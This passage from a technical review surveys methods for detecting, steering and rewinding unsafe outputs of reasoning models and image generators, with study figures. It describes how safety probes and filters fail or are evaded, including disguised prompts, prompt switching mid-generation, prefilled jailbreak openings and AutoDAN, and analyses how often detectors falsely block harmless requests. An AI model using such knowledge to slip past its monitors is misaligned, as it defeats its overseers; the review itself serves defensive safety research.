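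This seems to conflict with the estimate that a reliable prediction takes half of the reasoning, but an outcome can be settled before a probe can detect it. The studies also differ in their methods. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests (313 in the test of partial reasoning) and models that had lost some of their safety training. Ri and colleagues trained their probes on thousands of harmful and harmless requests, which makes the task easier.

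How a probe reads the activations also greatly affects how well it predicts harm. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, predicted harmful answers from the prompt and reasoning of seven models. Probes that read only the latest token averaged an AUROC of 72.0%. Their scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, which would make any stopping rule based on them unreliable. Probes that kept the highest value each of their internal features had reached so far averaged 92.5% and gave much steadier scores.

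These scores also give some evidence that a probe detects more than the content of the request. As the model moved from reading the prompt to reasoning about it, the average harm score dropped when the final answer was going to be safe but stayed higher when it was going to be harmful. The request is the same before and after that transition, so the drop must reflect how the model processes it.

The method is weakest when the text of the reasoning doesn't match the answer, which is also when it would be most useful. This happened in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues looked only at these cases, their probes caught about 40% of them at a 5% false positive rate.

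### False alarms on reasoning that ends in a refusal

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat without a key. The model's reasoning might restate the request, list two ways locksmiths open such doors, include the fact that the flat belongs to someone else, and end with a plan to suggest calling the landlord. A detector that stops generation at the first high score would stop it at the locksmiths' methods, before the sentence that shows the score was wrong. The user would then lose a good answer.

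Reasoning about a harmful request is likely to produce such high scores because it repeats the wording of the request and may consider how to comply before rejecting the idea. It can also run to thousands of tokens, which gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues list blocking sensitive but harmless text as one of the two main weaknesses of streaming detectors, and reasoning that weighs a dangerous request contains a lot of such text.

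A sentence in a model's reasoning that leans towards compliance is weak evidence that the model will comply. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the pieces of reasoning changed direction at least once. The researchers then generated 100 answers from the text before each change and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers. In about three quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers already agreed with each other before the change. The changes that did have an effect nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text suggested, but a detector that reacts to every change will mostly react to ones with no detectable effect.

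Existing detectors have had little training on reasoning. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final answers and leave reasoning to a future version. The Qwen team did include reasoning in their training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a detection rate of about 66.8% within the first 128 tokens on 569 harmful examples with reasoning. Because the test contains only harmful examples, it doesn't measure how often the detector would interrupt a model that was going to refuse.

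Newer data has the same gap. *HarmThoughts* (2026) provides 1,018 pieces of reasoning, with each of their 56,931 sentences labelled by its role in moving towards or away from harmful compliance. These labels should help developers find where reasoning turns towards harm. But the dataset includes only reasoning that earlier annotators judged harmful or partly harmful, so training a detector on it alone would provide no clearly safe examples. The natural remedy would be matched pairs of reasoning in which the same request leads once to a refusal and once to compliance.

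Until such data exists, the best use of a high score depends on whether the user can see the reasoning. A dangerous sentence in hidden reasoning does no direct harm, so the service can let the model finish reasoning and use the score to decide how closely to check the answer. A service that displays the reasoning has to treat it as output, because a synthesis route shown there is just as usable if the answer omits it.

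## Detecting an unsafe image before it is finished

A check on an image after 10 of 50 denoising steps covers the whole picture, though under heavy noise, while an early check on a text answer covers only its opening. How much a detector can identify in the noisy image depends on how well the generator can already separate the picture from the noise.

### What shows through the noise

At each step, subtracting the predicted noise from the current state $z$ gives a guess at the clean image. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use this guess as a preview to score pictures during generation. In terms of the predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ and the signal share $a$, which rises from nearly 0 in pure noise to 1 in the finished image, the preview is

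$$\hat{x} = \frac{z - \sqrt{1-a}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{a}}$$

The state itself is $z = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the true noise. Substituting this into the formula shows how far off the preview is:

$$\hat{x} - x = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}}\,(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon})$$

Any error in the predicted noise is therefore multiplied by a factor that starts out large. Take a point in the image whose true value is 0.5, and suppose the noise estimate there is 0.1 too low:

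| Signal share $a$ | Error multiplied by | Value in the preview |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

The errors are mainly in fine detail. At a signal share of 0.01, the noise at a single point is about ten times as strong as the image. But noise varies randomly from point to point, so averaging over an area partly cancels it out. Over a patch of 100 points, the average noise is only about as strong as the image. The generator can therefore estimate large shapes when it can't yet estimate small features, so early previews show the layout of a scene before its details.

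Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, predict a velocity $v$ that points from the noise towards the image. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1 during generation, the preview is $z + (1-t)v$. This formula doesn't divide by a small number, but the difficulty is the same because an early velocity prediction already contains an estimate of the whole image.

Han and Lee compared previews with finished pictures using CLIP, a model that represents the content of an image as a list of numbers. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, the similarity passed 0.90 (out of 1) after about 35 of 50 steps and 0.95 after about 40. A safety detector may need far fewer steps. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) gave a generator a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step only, then switched to one about a dog on the grass. The finished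 picture still contained blood. This is only one example, but it suggests that even the first step can affect what appears in the finished picture.

A picture that passes an early check can still end up unsafe, because later steps also affect the result. Han and Lee ran the experiment in the other direction, starting with a harmless prompt and switching to a sexual one partway through, while also nudging the latent towards an unsafe result. When they switched after 35 of 50 steps, 65% of the pictures still came out inappropriate, compared with 44% when they used the sexual prompt throughout and didn't nudge the latent. Only someone who controls the generator can do this, and that person could also turn the detector off.

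### Reading the generator's own signals

The most direct approach skips the preview and classifies the predicted noise. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small neural network on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. Their detector, IGD, averaged 92.5% accuracy across plain unsafe prompts and prompts disguised to get past text filters. The best of seven text-based detectors reached 65%. Much of that gap comes from the text detectors' thresholds. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the best text detector scored 92.0% and IGD scored 96.8%.

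IGD's accuracy on the plain prompts changed over the course of generation in an unexpected way:

| Step | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 88.2% | 90.3% |

IGD did best at step 5, when the picture was least clear, and got worse over the next ten steps. This suggests that it doesn't rely on the emerging picture, because a detector that did should improve as the picture becomes clearer.

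The labels may explain this, because they depended on where each prompt came from, whatever the picture showed. Examples were labeled unsafe if their prompts came from I2P, a collection of users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and harmless if their prompts were captions of ordinary photographs. Han and Lee assembled a test set from I2P in the same way and found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made an inappropriate picture for 41% of the prompts. IGD flagged about 90% of its I2P test prompts. If a similar share of those prompts led to inappropriate pictures, more than half of the flags were on prompts that would have produced an acceptable picture.

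Liu and colleagues labelled the pictures themselves. Their detector, Wukong, uses the generator's cross-attention layers, which connect each word of a prompt to the parts of the image it affects. Wukong keeps the trained weights of one such layer but replaces the prompt with seven risk terms, such as "violence" and "sexual". A small network then turns the image's response to each term into a probability. Wukong stops generation if any of the seven probabilities exceeds 0.5 at step 10 of 50.

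To train Wukong, Liu and colleagues wrote 7,640 prompts with the help of a language model and generated ten pictures from each, using a different random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) for every picture. GPT-4o-mini labelled the finished pictures, and the researchers checked about a tenth of them by hand. Wukong's accuracy was 94.5% on held-out prompts from this dataset and 85.8% on I2P, compared with 76.1% and 74.9% for the best text detector. Wukong's AUROC was above 0.7 after one step and peaked within the first ten.

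### Reading a rough version of the picture

A service could also decode the unfinished latent into pixels and run an image filter on the result, but ordinary filters fail on unfinished images. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the widely used filter Falconsai on images at step 20 of 50, and it flagged every one, safe or unsafe. Decoding also takes considerable time and memory, because the usual decoder is a large neural network.

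FlowGuard, released in April 2026, replaces that decoder with a linear one, in which each pixel is a weighted sum of numbers in the latent plus a constant. The linear decoder produces a recognisable picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and its weights can be learned from only 100 examples. FlowGuard then blurs the picture slightly to remove the finest noise and passes it to an image classifier. The classifier is trained in stages, first on nearly finished pictures and then on noisier ones. Without those stages, it did well only around steps 20 to 25, the noise level it had trained on.

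Every generator's latents are decoded into ordinary pictures, so one classifier can work for all of them. Yang, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on five generators and tested it on four others, for which they fitted only the linear decoder. At step 20, F1 was 86% to 90% on the generators used in training and 74% to 88% on the new ones. Average F1 across generators rose from about 75% at the earliest steps tested to 95% at the end, as expected for a classifier that depends on the picture.

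FlowGuard decodes the noisy state directly. Estimating the clean image first would remove much of the noise with almost no extra computation, and *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The system, which Alibaba released in September 2026, first grades each prompt using the generator's own encoding of it. It blocks the worst prompts and steers generation by modifying risky ones. For every request that isn't blocked, a second detector then checks the estimated clean latent halfway through generation or slightly earlier.

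The five generators in these tests need only 9 to 20 steps, and the detector checks the image about halfway through, after step 4 of 9 for Z-Image-Turbo. It looks for sexual content, gore and five copyrighted characters. Its average F1 on Z-Image-Turbo was 92.9%, compared with 93.1% for a similar detector on finished pictures. On the other four generators it trailed by 0.4 to 1.7 points, so waiting for the finished picture added little accuracy.

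### CSTI: the difference the prompt makes

Li, Wu and colleagues released their detector, CSTI, in October 2026. It compares the generator's activations with and without the prompt at a layer near the middle of the network. The activations form many channels, each covering the whole image. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers, the mean of the differences and their root mean square, which measures their size regardless of sign.

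The mean and the root mean square are both necessary. If the prompt raises a channel by 0.4 in one half of the picture and lowers it by 0.4 in the other, the mean is 0 but the root mean square is 0.4. If it raises the channel by 0.4 everywhere, both are 0.4. If it lowers the channel by 0.4 everywhere, the root mean square is still 0.4 but the mean is −0.4. CSTI detected 85.9% of unsafe requests with the mean alone, 82.6% with the root mean square alone, and 94.5% with both.

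CSTI combines the numbers from its readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 into one list. A layer with 1,280 channels would give 7,680 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces the list to 128 numbers, and a linear classifier adds these up with learned weights into a single score. Each generator and each type of risk (nudity or violence) gets its own classifier, trained on 144 examples of the risk and 256 harmless ones. None of the training examples are attack prompts.

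The threshold comes from another 200 harmless prompts, using the same kind of calibration that Schirmer and colleagues used for text. Li, Wu and colleagues limited false positives to 7.5%, so CSTI stops a request if at most 14 of the 200 harmless prompts score at least as high.

In the tests, CSTI's false positive rate averaged 4.2%, which is within the limit. But versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 had rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4% under the same procedure. Rates that far above the limit suggest that the calibration prompts differed from the test prompts. The limit holds only when the two sets are similar, so the full version could also exceed it on different prompts.

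For their main comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of 300 harmless test prompts. This puts the detectors on an equal footing, although a real service has to choose its threshold before it sees the requests. The table gives the average share of unsafe requests detected, with nudity and violence counting equally:

| Detector | Worst of five generators | Best of five generators |
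|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| IGD | 75.9% | 90.8% |
| Wukong | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Text classifier | 25.0% | 25.0% |

CSTI came first in 37 of 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. Its lowest result was 78.4%, on disguised prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The text classifier was an off-the-shelf model, and several of the collections contain prompts written to evade such models. Two stronger prompt-based detectors averaged between 40% and 43%. These figures are weak evidence of how well a text detector trained for the same task would do.

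CSTI reaches most of its accuracy very early. With step 5 alone, it detected 88.4% of nudity requests and 85.2% of violence requests. With step 15 alone, its overall rate was 92.2%, and combining all three steps raised it to 94.5%.

Harmless requests that sound risky are harder to classify. A request for a painting of a nude statue in a museum, for example, uses most of the same words as a request for pornography. Li, Wu and colleagues tested detectors on 1,600 prompts from the OVERT-mini benchmark that are harmless but close to unsafe subjects. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, while the text classifier flagged 38.4%. IGD and Wukong flagged between 16% and 20%. CSTI and the other trainable detectors had first been adapted to 200 prompts from the same benchmark. The results don't include how many unsafe requests CSTI still caught afterward,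 so some of the improvement may have come from missing more of them.

### Do they detect the picture or the request?

The five detectors learned from different kinds of labels, which largely determine what a high score means:

| Detector | What it reads | When | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | Source of the prompt |
| Wukong | Response to risk terms | Step 10 of 50 | Finished picture |
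| FlowGuard | Rough picture | Step 20 of 50 | Finished picture |
| InGuard | Estimated clean latent | 44% to 50% of steps | Finished picture |
| CSTI | Effect of the prompt | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | Type of request |

Risky requests that would have given a safe picture, which CSTI aims to stop as well, could be very common. Wang, Li and colleagues ran several of the same prompt collections through Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of one of the generators in the CSTI tests, and counted the sexually explicit pictures:

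| Prompt collection | Explicit pictures, Z-Image-Turbo | Requests CSTI flagged, Z-Image |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion (disguised prompts) | 11% | 93% |
| I2P | 16% | 96% |
| Ring-A-Bell (disguised prompts) | 50% | 99% |

The two versions may behave differently, and the count of explicit pictures used a strict definition. Even so, most of the stops in the first two collections probably did not prevent an explicit picture, though they might still discourage attacks.

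Screening prompts has the same problem. In *InGuard*'s tests, prompt classifiers caught between 93% and 99% of the requests that led to unsafe pictures, but they also flagged between 35% and 49% of the requests that led to safe ones. The test set is full of risky prompts, so the false-alarm rate would be much lower in ordinary use. The complete InGuard system blocked or noticeably altered only 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, but that measure leaves out risky-sounding prompts that gave safe pictures, where mistakes are most likely.

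Some evidence suggests that FlowGuard's detector responds to the picture itself. The detector never receives the prompt. All the prompts in its tests came from one category, toxicity, and roughly half the pictures were unsafe, so it couldn't succeed by separating offensive requests from photo captions, as IGD could.

In InGuard's tests on the generator FLUX.2-klein, only 30.5% of the sexual prompts produced an explicit picture. A rule that flagged all of these prompts would have an F1 of about 47% for sexual content. Even with perfect scores for gore and copyrighted characters, its average F1 across all three categories would be at most 82%. The halfway detector averaged 87.7%, so it must have distinguished many of the prompts that led to explicit pictures from those that didn't. It may have done this partly by detecting how explicit each prompt was.

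The cleanest test would hold the prompt fixed and vary only the random seed, much as the matched pairs do for text. If the same prompt gives a safe picture with one seed and an unsafe picture with another, a detector that responds only to the prompt cannot tell them apart better than chance.

Liu and colleagues' dataset includes the prompts this test needs, ones that gave both safe and unsafe pictures. About 54% of the pictures were unsafe, and 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts, so at least 40% of the prompts, or about 3,050, must have given both kinds. By the same calculation, at least 56% of the I2P prompts did so. However, the main results for Wukong use one picture per prompt and pool all the prompts, so they don't compare seeds. The main tests of the other detectors don't either.

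Wukong's 94.5% accuracy doesn't show how much of its performance comes from the individual picture rather than the prompt. A detector that used only the exact rate at which each prompt in the dataset leads to unsafe pictures could score anywhere from 64% to 96%, depending on how those pictures are spread over the prompts. Scoring Wukong separately on each of the mixed prompts would show the picture's contribution, and the data for this already exist.

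Until someone runs that test, a service that wants to block unsafe pictures has better reason to trust a detector like FlowGuard or the one in InGuard, whose labels and inputs both come from the picture. CSTI is the stronger choice for blocking unsafe requests, particularly disguised ones.

### How much computing an early stop saves

Stopping after step 15 of 50 avoids 70% of the denoising steps. In Li, Wu and colleagues' measurements, the time for a blocked request fell by between 61% and 72%, for example from 6.6 to 1.9 seconds on Stable Diffusion XL. These savings apply only to requests that the detector blocks. If a service blocks a share $b$ of its requests after $h$ of $T$ steps, the overall saving in steps is

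$$b\left(1 - \frac{h}{T}\right)$$

A service that blocks 1% of requests would save 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7%. Even one that blocks 10% would save only 7%.

The detector also has to run on every request. In Liu and colleagues' timings, Wukong's classifier takes slightly less time than one denoising step, or about 1.6% of a full run. If the service blocks 1% of requests at step 10, it saves about 0.8% of total generation time, which is less than the detector uses. The detector could still save time overall if it replaced a check on finished pictures, since that check takes time too. CSTI's linear classifier should need much less computation.

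False stops make the savings look larger than they are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are risky, and a detector catches 94.5% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It stops about 9 risky requests and 50 harmless ones. This avoids about 2,100 of 50,000 denoising steps, or 4%, but more than four fifths of that saving comes from stopping harmless requests. If each of those users tries again and gets an image, the second attempts take about 2,500 steps, so the service does more work than it would have without the detector.

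All these results are for still images. Video takes much longer to generate, so each correct stop would save more computing, but Wang, Li and colleagues leave video to future work.

Early detection also protects users less for images than for text, because most image services, unlike streaming chatbots, show nothing until the output is done. Unless the service displays previews, checking the finished picture prevents as much exposure as checking at step 15. The early check mainly saves time and computing, and it may catch some disguised requests that a filter for finished pictures would miss.

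A service can therefore be cautious about stopping early. It could set a high threshold at step 15 so that it stops only the clearest cases, and have a second detector examine doubtful pictures once they are finished. Each doubtful picture takes 35 more steps, but nobody sees it before the final check, and fewer people lose a picture that would have been fine.

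## Steering or rewinding the output instead of ending it

When a service stops an output, the user gets nothing, even if the detector was wrong. Steering keeps the generation going but moves it towards something safer. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "japanese body" 100 times. Although the prompt doesn't ask for nudity, more than 75% of the pictures showed it, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. A perfect detector would have refused more than three-quarters of these requests because of a bias in the generator. Steering reduced the share of nude pictures to 12%, and every request still produced a picture.

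A false alarm also does less harm if it only changes the output a little, so a service that steers outputs can act on weaker evidence than one that stops them.

### Pushing an image away from a concept

The 2022 method, SLD, builds on classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise. SLD adds a third prediction at each step, conditioned on a fixed list of unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and drug use. If $c$ is the user's prompt and $u$ the unwanted list, the combined prediction is

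$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + s\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z,u) - \epsilon(z)]$$

The guidance scale $s$ is the earlier $1 + w$. The strength $\mu$ varies from point to point in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; k\,|\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z,u)|) & \text{if } \epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z,u) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes a cap at 1.) The recommended values of $k$ run from 100 to 3,000, so even a tiny difference reaches the cap, and most points get either the full push or none. The threshold $\lambda$ decides which points get it. The table shows three invented points with $s = 4$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$:

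| Point | No prompt | User's prompt | Unwanted list | Result without SLD | Result with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At A, the prompt and the unwanted list both raise the prediction, so SLD pushes it back down. At B, they move it in opposite directions, and SLD makes no change. At C, both lower the prediction, but SLD still makes no change because its rule depends on the sign of the difference. Raising $\lambda$ makes SLD also act on points like C, along with many that have little to do with the unwanted subjects.

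### When to start pushing

The layout of a picture forms first, so a strong push in the first few steps can produce a completely different scene. SLD therefore has a warm-up period during which it applies no push. If the warm-up is too long, the unwanted content is already in place and a later push may only soften it. Schramowski and colleagues recommend waiting 5 to 20 steps and never more than half the run. During the warm-up, SLD keeps a running average of the push it would have applied, so that it can push harder at first where unwanted content has been building up.

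They tested four settings on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the collection of risky user prompts that several image detectors were later tested on, with ten pictures per prompt:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.8 |

FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. The stronger settings also push harder and at more points, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The classifiers used to count inappropriate pictures have a false positive rate of about 9%, so many of the pictures flagged at the maximum setting may have been fine.

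Steering hardly changed how well the pictures matched their prompts. In a user study, about 63% of judgements rated the steered picture at least as good as the original. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer steered pictures, but the 63% includes ties, and the other 37% favoured the original.

The weak setting removes superficial blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to turn a nude into a figure in a bikini, and the two strongest settings add more clothing.

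### Choosing where and how hard to push

SLD applies the same rule to every picture, whereas DAG, the method in *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first locates the nudity and then steers only that part of the picture. It locates the nudity using the generator's cross-attention, as the detector Wukong does. With the words "nude person" alone, the attention spread into the background and also highlighted a cat, so Li, Zhang and colleagues used eight pictures, five with nudity and three without, to adjust the words' numerical encoding until the attention matched the outlines of exposed bodies.

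DAG sets the strength of the push by multiplying the detected region's share of the picture by 5, then by a factor between 1 and 5 that rises with the attention at each point. A nude figure that fills 40% of the picture gets a push between 2 and 10, and a statue that fills 2% gets one between 0.1 and 0.5. DAG applies no push if attention is below 0.5 at every point.

The researchers generated four pictures for each of 931 sexual prompts and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. They measured quality and prompt fit on 1,000 harmless captions:

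| Method | Exposed body parts | Prompt fit (higher is better) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1,070 | 0.70 | 58.0 |
| SLD, strong | 207 | 0.64 | 62.9 |
| DAG | 86 | 0.72 | 58.2 |
| SalUn (retrained generator) | 0 | 0.42 | 80.3 |

FID depends on the number of pictures, so these values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. SalUn, which changes the generator's weights to stop it producing nudity, removed all of it but did much worse on harmless captions. DAG was less effective against disguised prompts, reducing the count on the MMA-Diffusion collection by 78%, from 2,732 to 612.

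DAG begins after five steps, which can be too late when a prompt triggers an unsafe image that the generator has memorised from its training data. The picture can settle within those first steps, and later steering then has little effect. DAG also depends on detecting the unsafe content. When Li, Wu and colleagues tested it as a detector on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught only 39% of the requests in one collection of violent prompts and 23% in another.

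Han and Lee train a small neural network to set the strength of the push. Their push applies only where the prompt and an unsafe concept move the prediction in the same direction, and it uses the smaller of the two changes. At point A above, the prompt adds 0.10 and the unsafe concept 0.15, so the method takes 0.10, multiplies it by 3 and by the strength, which is between 0 and 1, and subtracts the result. At full strength, the prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.60, which is what the prompt gives without exaggeration. SLD pushed the same point to 0.30, lower than it would have been with no prompt. Han and Lee's method also treats point C like point A.

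The network chooses the strength every five steps, based on a summary of the latent, the current risk score and its memory of earlier steps. Han and Lee trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. It earned rewards for lowering the risk score and for a final picture that was safe, attractive and true to the prompt. It lost some for strong pushes and for moving far from the picture the generator would otherwise have made. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results were:

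| Method | Inappropriate, ordinary risky prompts | Inappropriate, disguised prompts | FID | Prompt fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41% | 49% | 14.4 | 0.33 |
| SLD, maximum | 23% | 20% | 18.8 | 0.29 |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 17.1 | 0.29 |
| Han and Lee | 21% | 17% | 15.8 | 0.30 |

SAFREE removes unsafe components from the encoding of the prompt. On ordinary risky prompts, the learned method was no safer than SAFREE in this comparison, though another table in the paper lists it at 19%. The learned method's clearer advantages are better picture quality and somewhat more resistance to disguised prompts. Learning when to steer seems to help, because a fixed strength of 0.5 raised FID to 17.2 and left more unsafe content.

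The best evidence on late corrections comes from their attack that switches to a sexual prompt partway through. Without steering, at least 60% of the pictures were inappropriate, no matter when the switch happened. With steering, the rate was 28% when the switch came after 15 of 50 steps, 33% after 25, and 48% after 35, when the network had only 15 steps left to correct the picture.

### Reweighting the next word

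Steering text works on the probabilities for the next token. It needs a value function, which estimates the chance that an answer will end safely if the model carries on from a given prefix. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines it as

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = P(\text{finished answer is safe} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

This is one minus the forecast score, provided the judge rates every finished answer as simply safe or unsafe. The software can multiply each candidate's probability by its value and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone has asked how toxic a pesticide is, and the answer so far reads "The compound is":

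| Next word | Model's probability | Chance of a safe ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 68% |
| made | 30% | 0.10 | 0.030 | 4% |
| banned | 20% | 0.95 | 0.190 | 27% |

"Made" probably leads to the synthesis route, so its probability falls from 30% to 4%, while the other two keep the same proportions to each other. By Bayes' rule, the new probabilities are the model's probabilities among only those answers that end safely. If the values were exact, reweighting at every token would always produce a safe answer. In practice, the values are estimates, so some harmful answers get through.

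A score that reflects only the request does no harm here. If a dangerous-sounding question lowers the value of every candidate to 0.3, the common factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Only differences between the candidates matter, and those come from the answer. But if the software instead discards every token whose value is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, the same question would leave no candidates.

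Reweighting for safety alone also favours refusals, because they are almost always safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses this with a score that weighs helpfulness against harm. It describes similar earlier methods, including Controlled Decoding from 2023, which uses a trained prefix scorer to shift next-token probabilities.

Reweighting also takes more computation than detection, because a detector scores each prefix once, while reweighting 20 candidates requires 20 scores for every token. Comparing longer pieces of text reduces the number of scores needed. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a probe on the language model Ling-3.0-flash. Among prefixes that were still safe, those with higher probe scores tended to have a larger share of unsafe endings across eight continuations. The researchers then sampled 24 different continuations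 of 64 tokens from each prefix and used the score to drop the risky ones. They had only 16 starting points, and another model judged which endings were unsafe.

### Taking text back

Backtracking lets a model detect and remove harmful text it has already written, whereas reweighting is meant to prevent such text from appearing. Zhang, Chi and colleagues gave language models a special reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024). When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which can help it write a safer second attempt.

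The researchers first showed the model harmful openings, each followed by the reset token and a safe answer, without training it to write the openings. Then they used pairs of answers to train it to prefer resetting after a harmful opening and continuing safely over finishing the harmful answer, and to prefer a safe answer over one that started safely, reset and turned harmful.

The first stage alone had little effect, because the models rarely used the token. After both stages, the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion. General helpfulness stayed about the same. When an attacker wrote the start of Llama's answer, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that", the attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, down from 85%. Backtracking was weaker against AutoDAN, an automated method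 for writing long jailbreak prompts, which still succeeded 37% of the time.

Llama reset in about half of its answers to these prompts, but the version without backtracking had given unsafe answers to only about 5%. Many of the resets must have been unnecessary, though a model that can start again may also begin more answers badly. The resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average, so a mistaken reset does little harm compared with losing the answer. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

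Starting again is wasteful when a long answer goes wrong near the end. A 2025 method called BSAFE instead marked the harmful passage and rewrote it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data made BSAFE's way. Its answers beat an ordinary model's in only 28% of comparisons judged by a stronger model. They made better data by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so that the correct continuation was already known. This raised the figure to 49%, close to parity.

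Their model writes a token that names the type of harm and another that gives the number of preceding tokens to delete, then carries on. After learning from these examples, it practised on its own answers while a second language model judged the results:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
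| Deletes a harmful passage and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves a harmful passage in place | −1 |

Under these rewards, deleting a passage is better than leaving it when the chance $p$ that it is harmful is above 3/7, or about 43%. This assumes that the rest of the answer is safe and that the model always continues well after a deletion. Deleting then earns $p - 0.5(1-p)$ on average, and leaving the passage earns $(1-p) - p$. A model that maximized its average reward would therefore delete some passages that are more likely harmless than harmful.

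Sel and colleagues tested the method on versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The ordinary models answered 24% to 28% of harmful requests from real conversations harmfully, while the backtracking models did so for 1% or 2%. When the researchers inserted harmful material partway through the answers, the rates were 68% to 81% for the ordinary models and 3% to 7% for the backtracking models. Blocking the deletion tokens raised the backtracking rate from 1% to 18% on requests without inserted material, so most of the protection came from deleting text rather than from writing safer text initially.

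Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. But those tests contain few sensitive questions, so they don't measure how often the model deletes acceptable text on a sensitive subject.

Backtracking also brings back the exposure problem. A successful deletion earns the same reward as never having written the passage, so training gives the model no reason to avoid a brief harmful passage that it can delete. If the service streams each token as it is generated, the user can read the passage before it disappears. Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer. Hiding a deleted passage of 40 tokens requires a buffer of at least 42, including the two control tokens, which adds a delay of about 0.8 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A full reset can discard any amount of text, so hiding it reliably means withholding the whole answer until it is finished.

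### Text that doesn't grow from left to right

Some language models write by denoising, much like image generators. In the common masked form, the answer starts as a row of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a word for every blank and keeps the predictions it is most confident about. The rest stay blank for the next step, so the model can fill in the last sentence before the first.

Such an answer has no prefix to cut off. Halfway through generation, it might read "Heat the ___ to ___ degrees, then add the ___". A detector trained on complete openings has not been trained on text with gaps, and the missing words may determine whether this is a recipe or a synthesis route. But the visible words come from all parts of the answer, so a harmful ending may show up early.

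Revision is easier than in ordinary text generation because the model can already fill gaps. The software can blank out a harmful passage and have the model fill it again, using the text on both sides. If the software blanks out too little, such as only the temperature in a synthesis route, the model will probably restore it from the surrounding instructions. The generation method must also allow words to become blank again, since many versions can't change a word once they have chosen it.

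A service can also reweight the output of these models by applying the value function to the candidates for each blank. But words chosen in the same step can be harmless separately and harmful together, so the software has to check the combination as well. Many of these models write in blocks from left to right, so a service can treat the finished blocks as a prefix and revise only the current one. The backtracking results above come from models that write one token at a time, so they don't show how well these methods work here.

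### Changes the user doesn't know about

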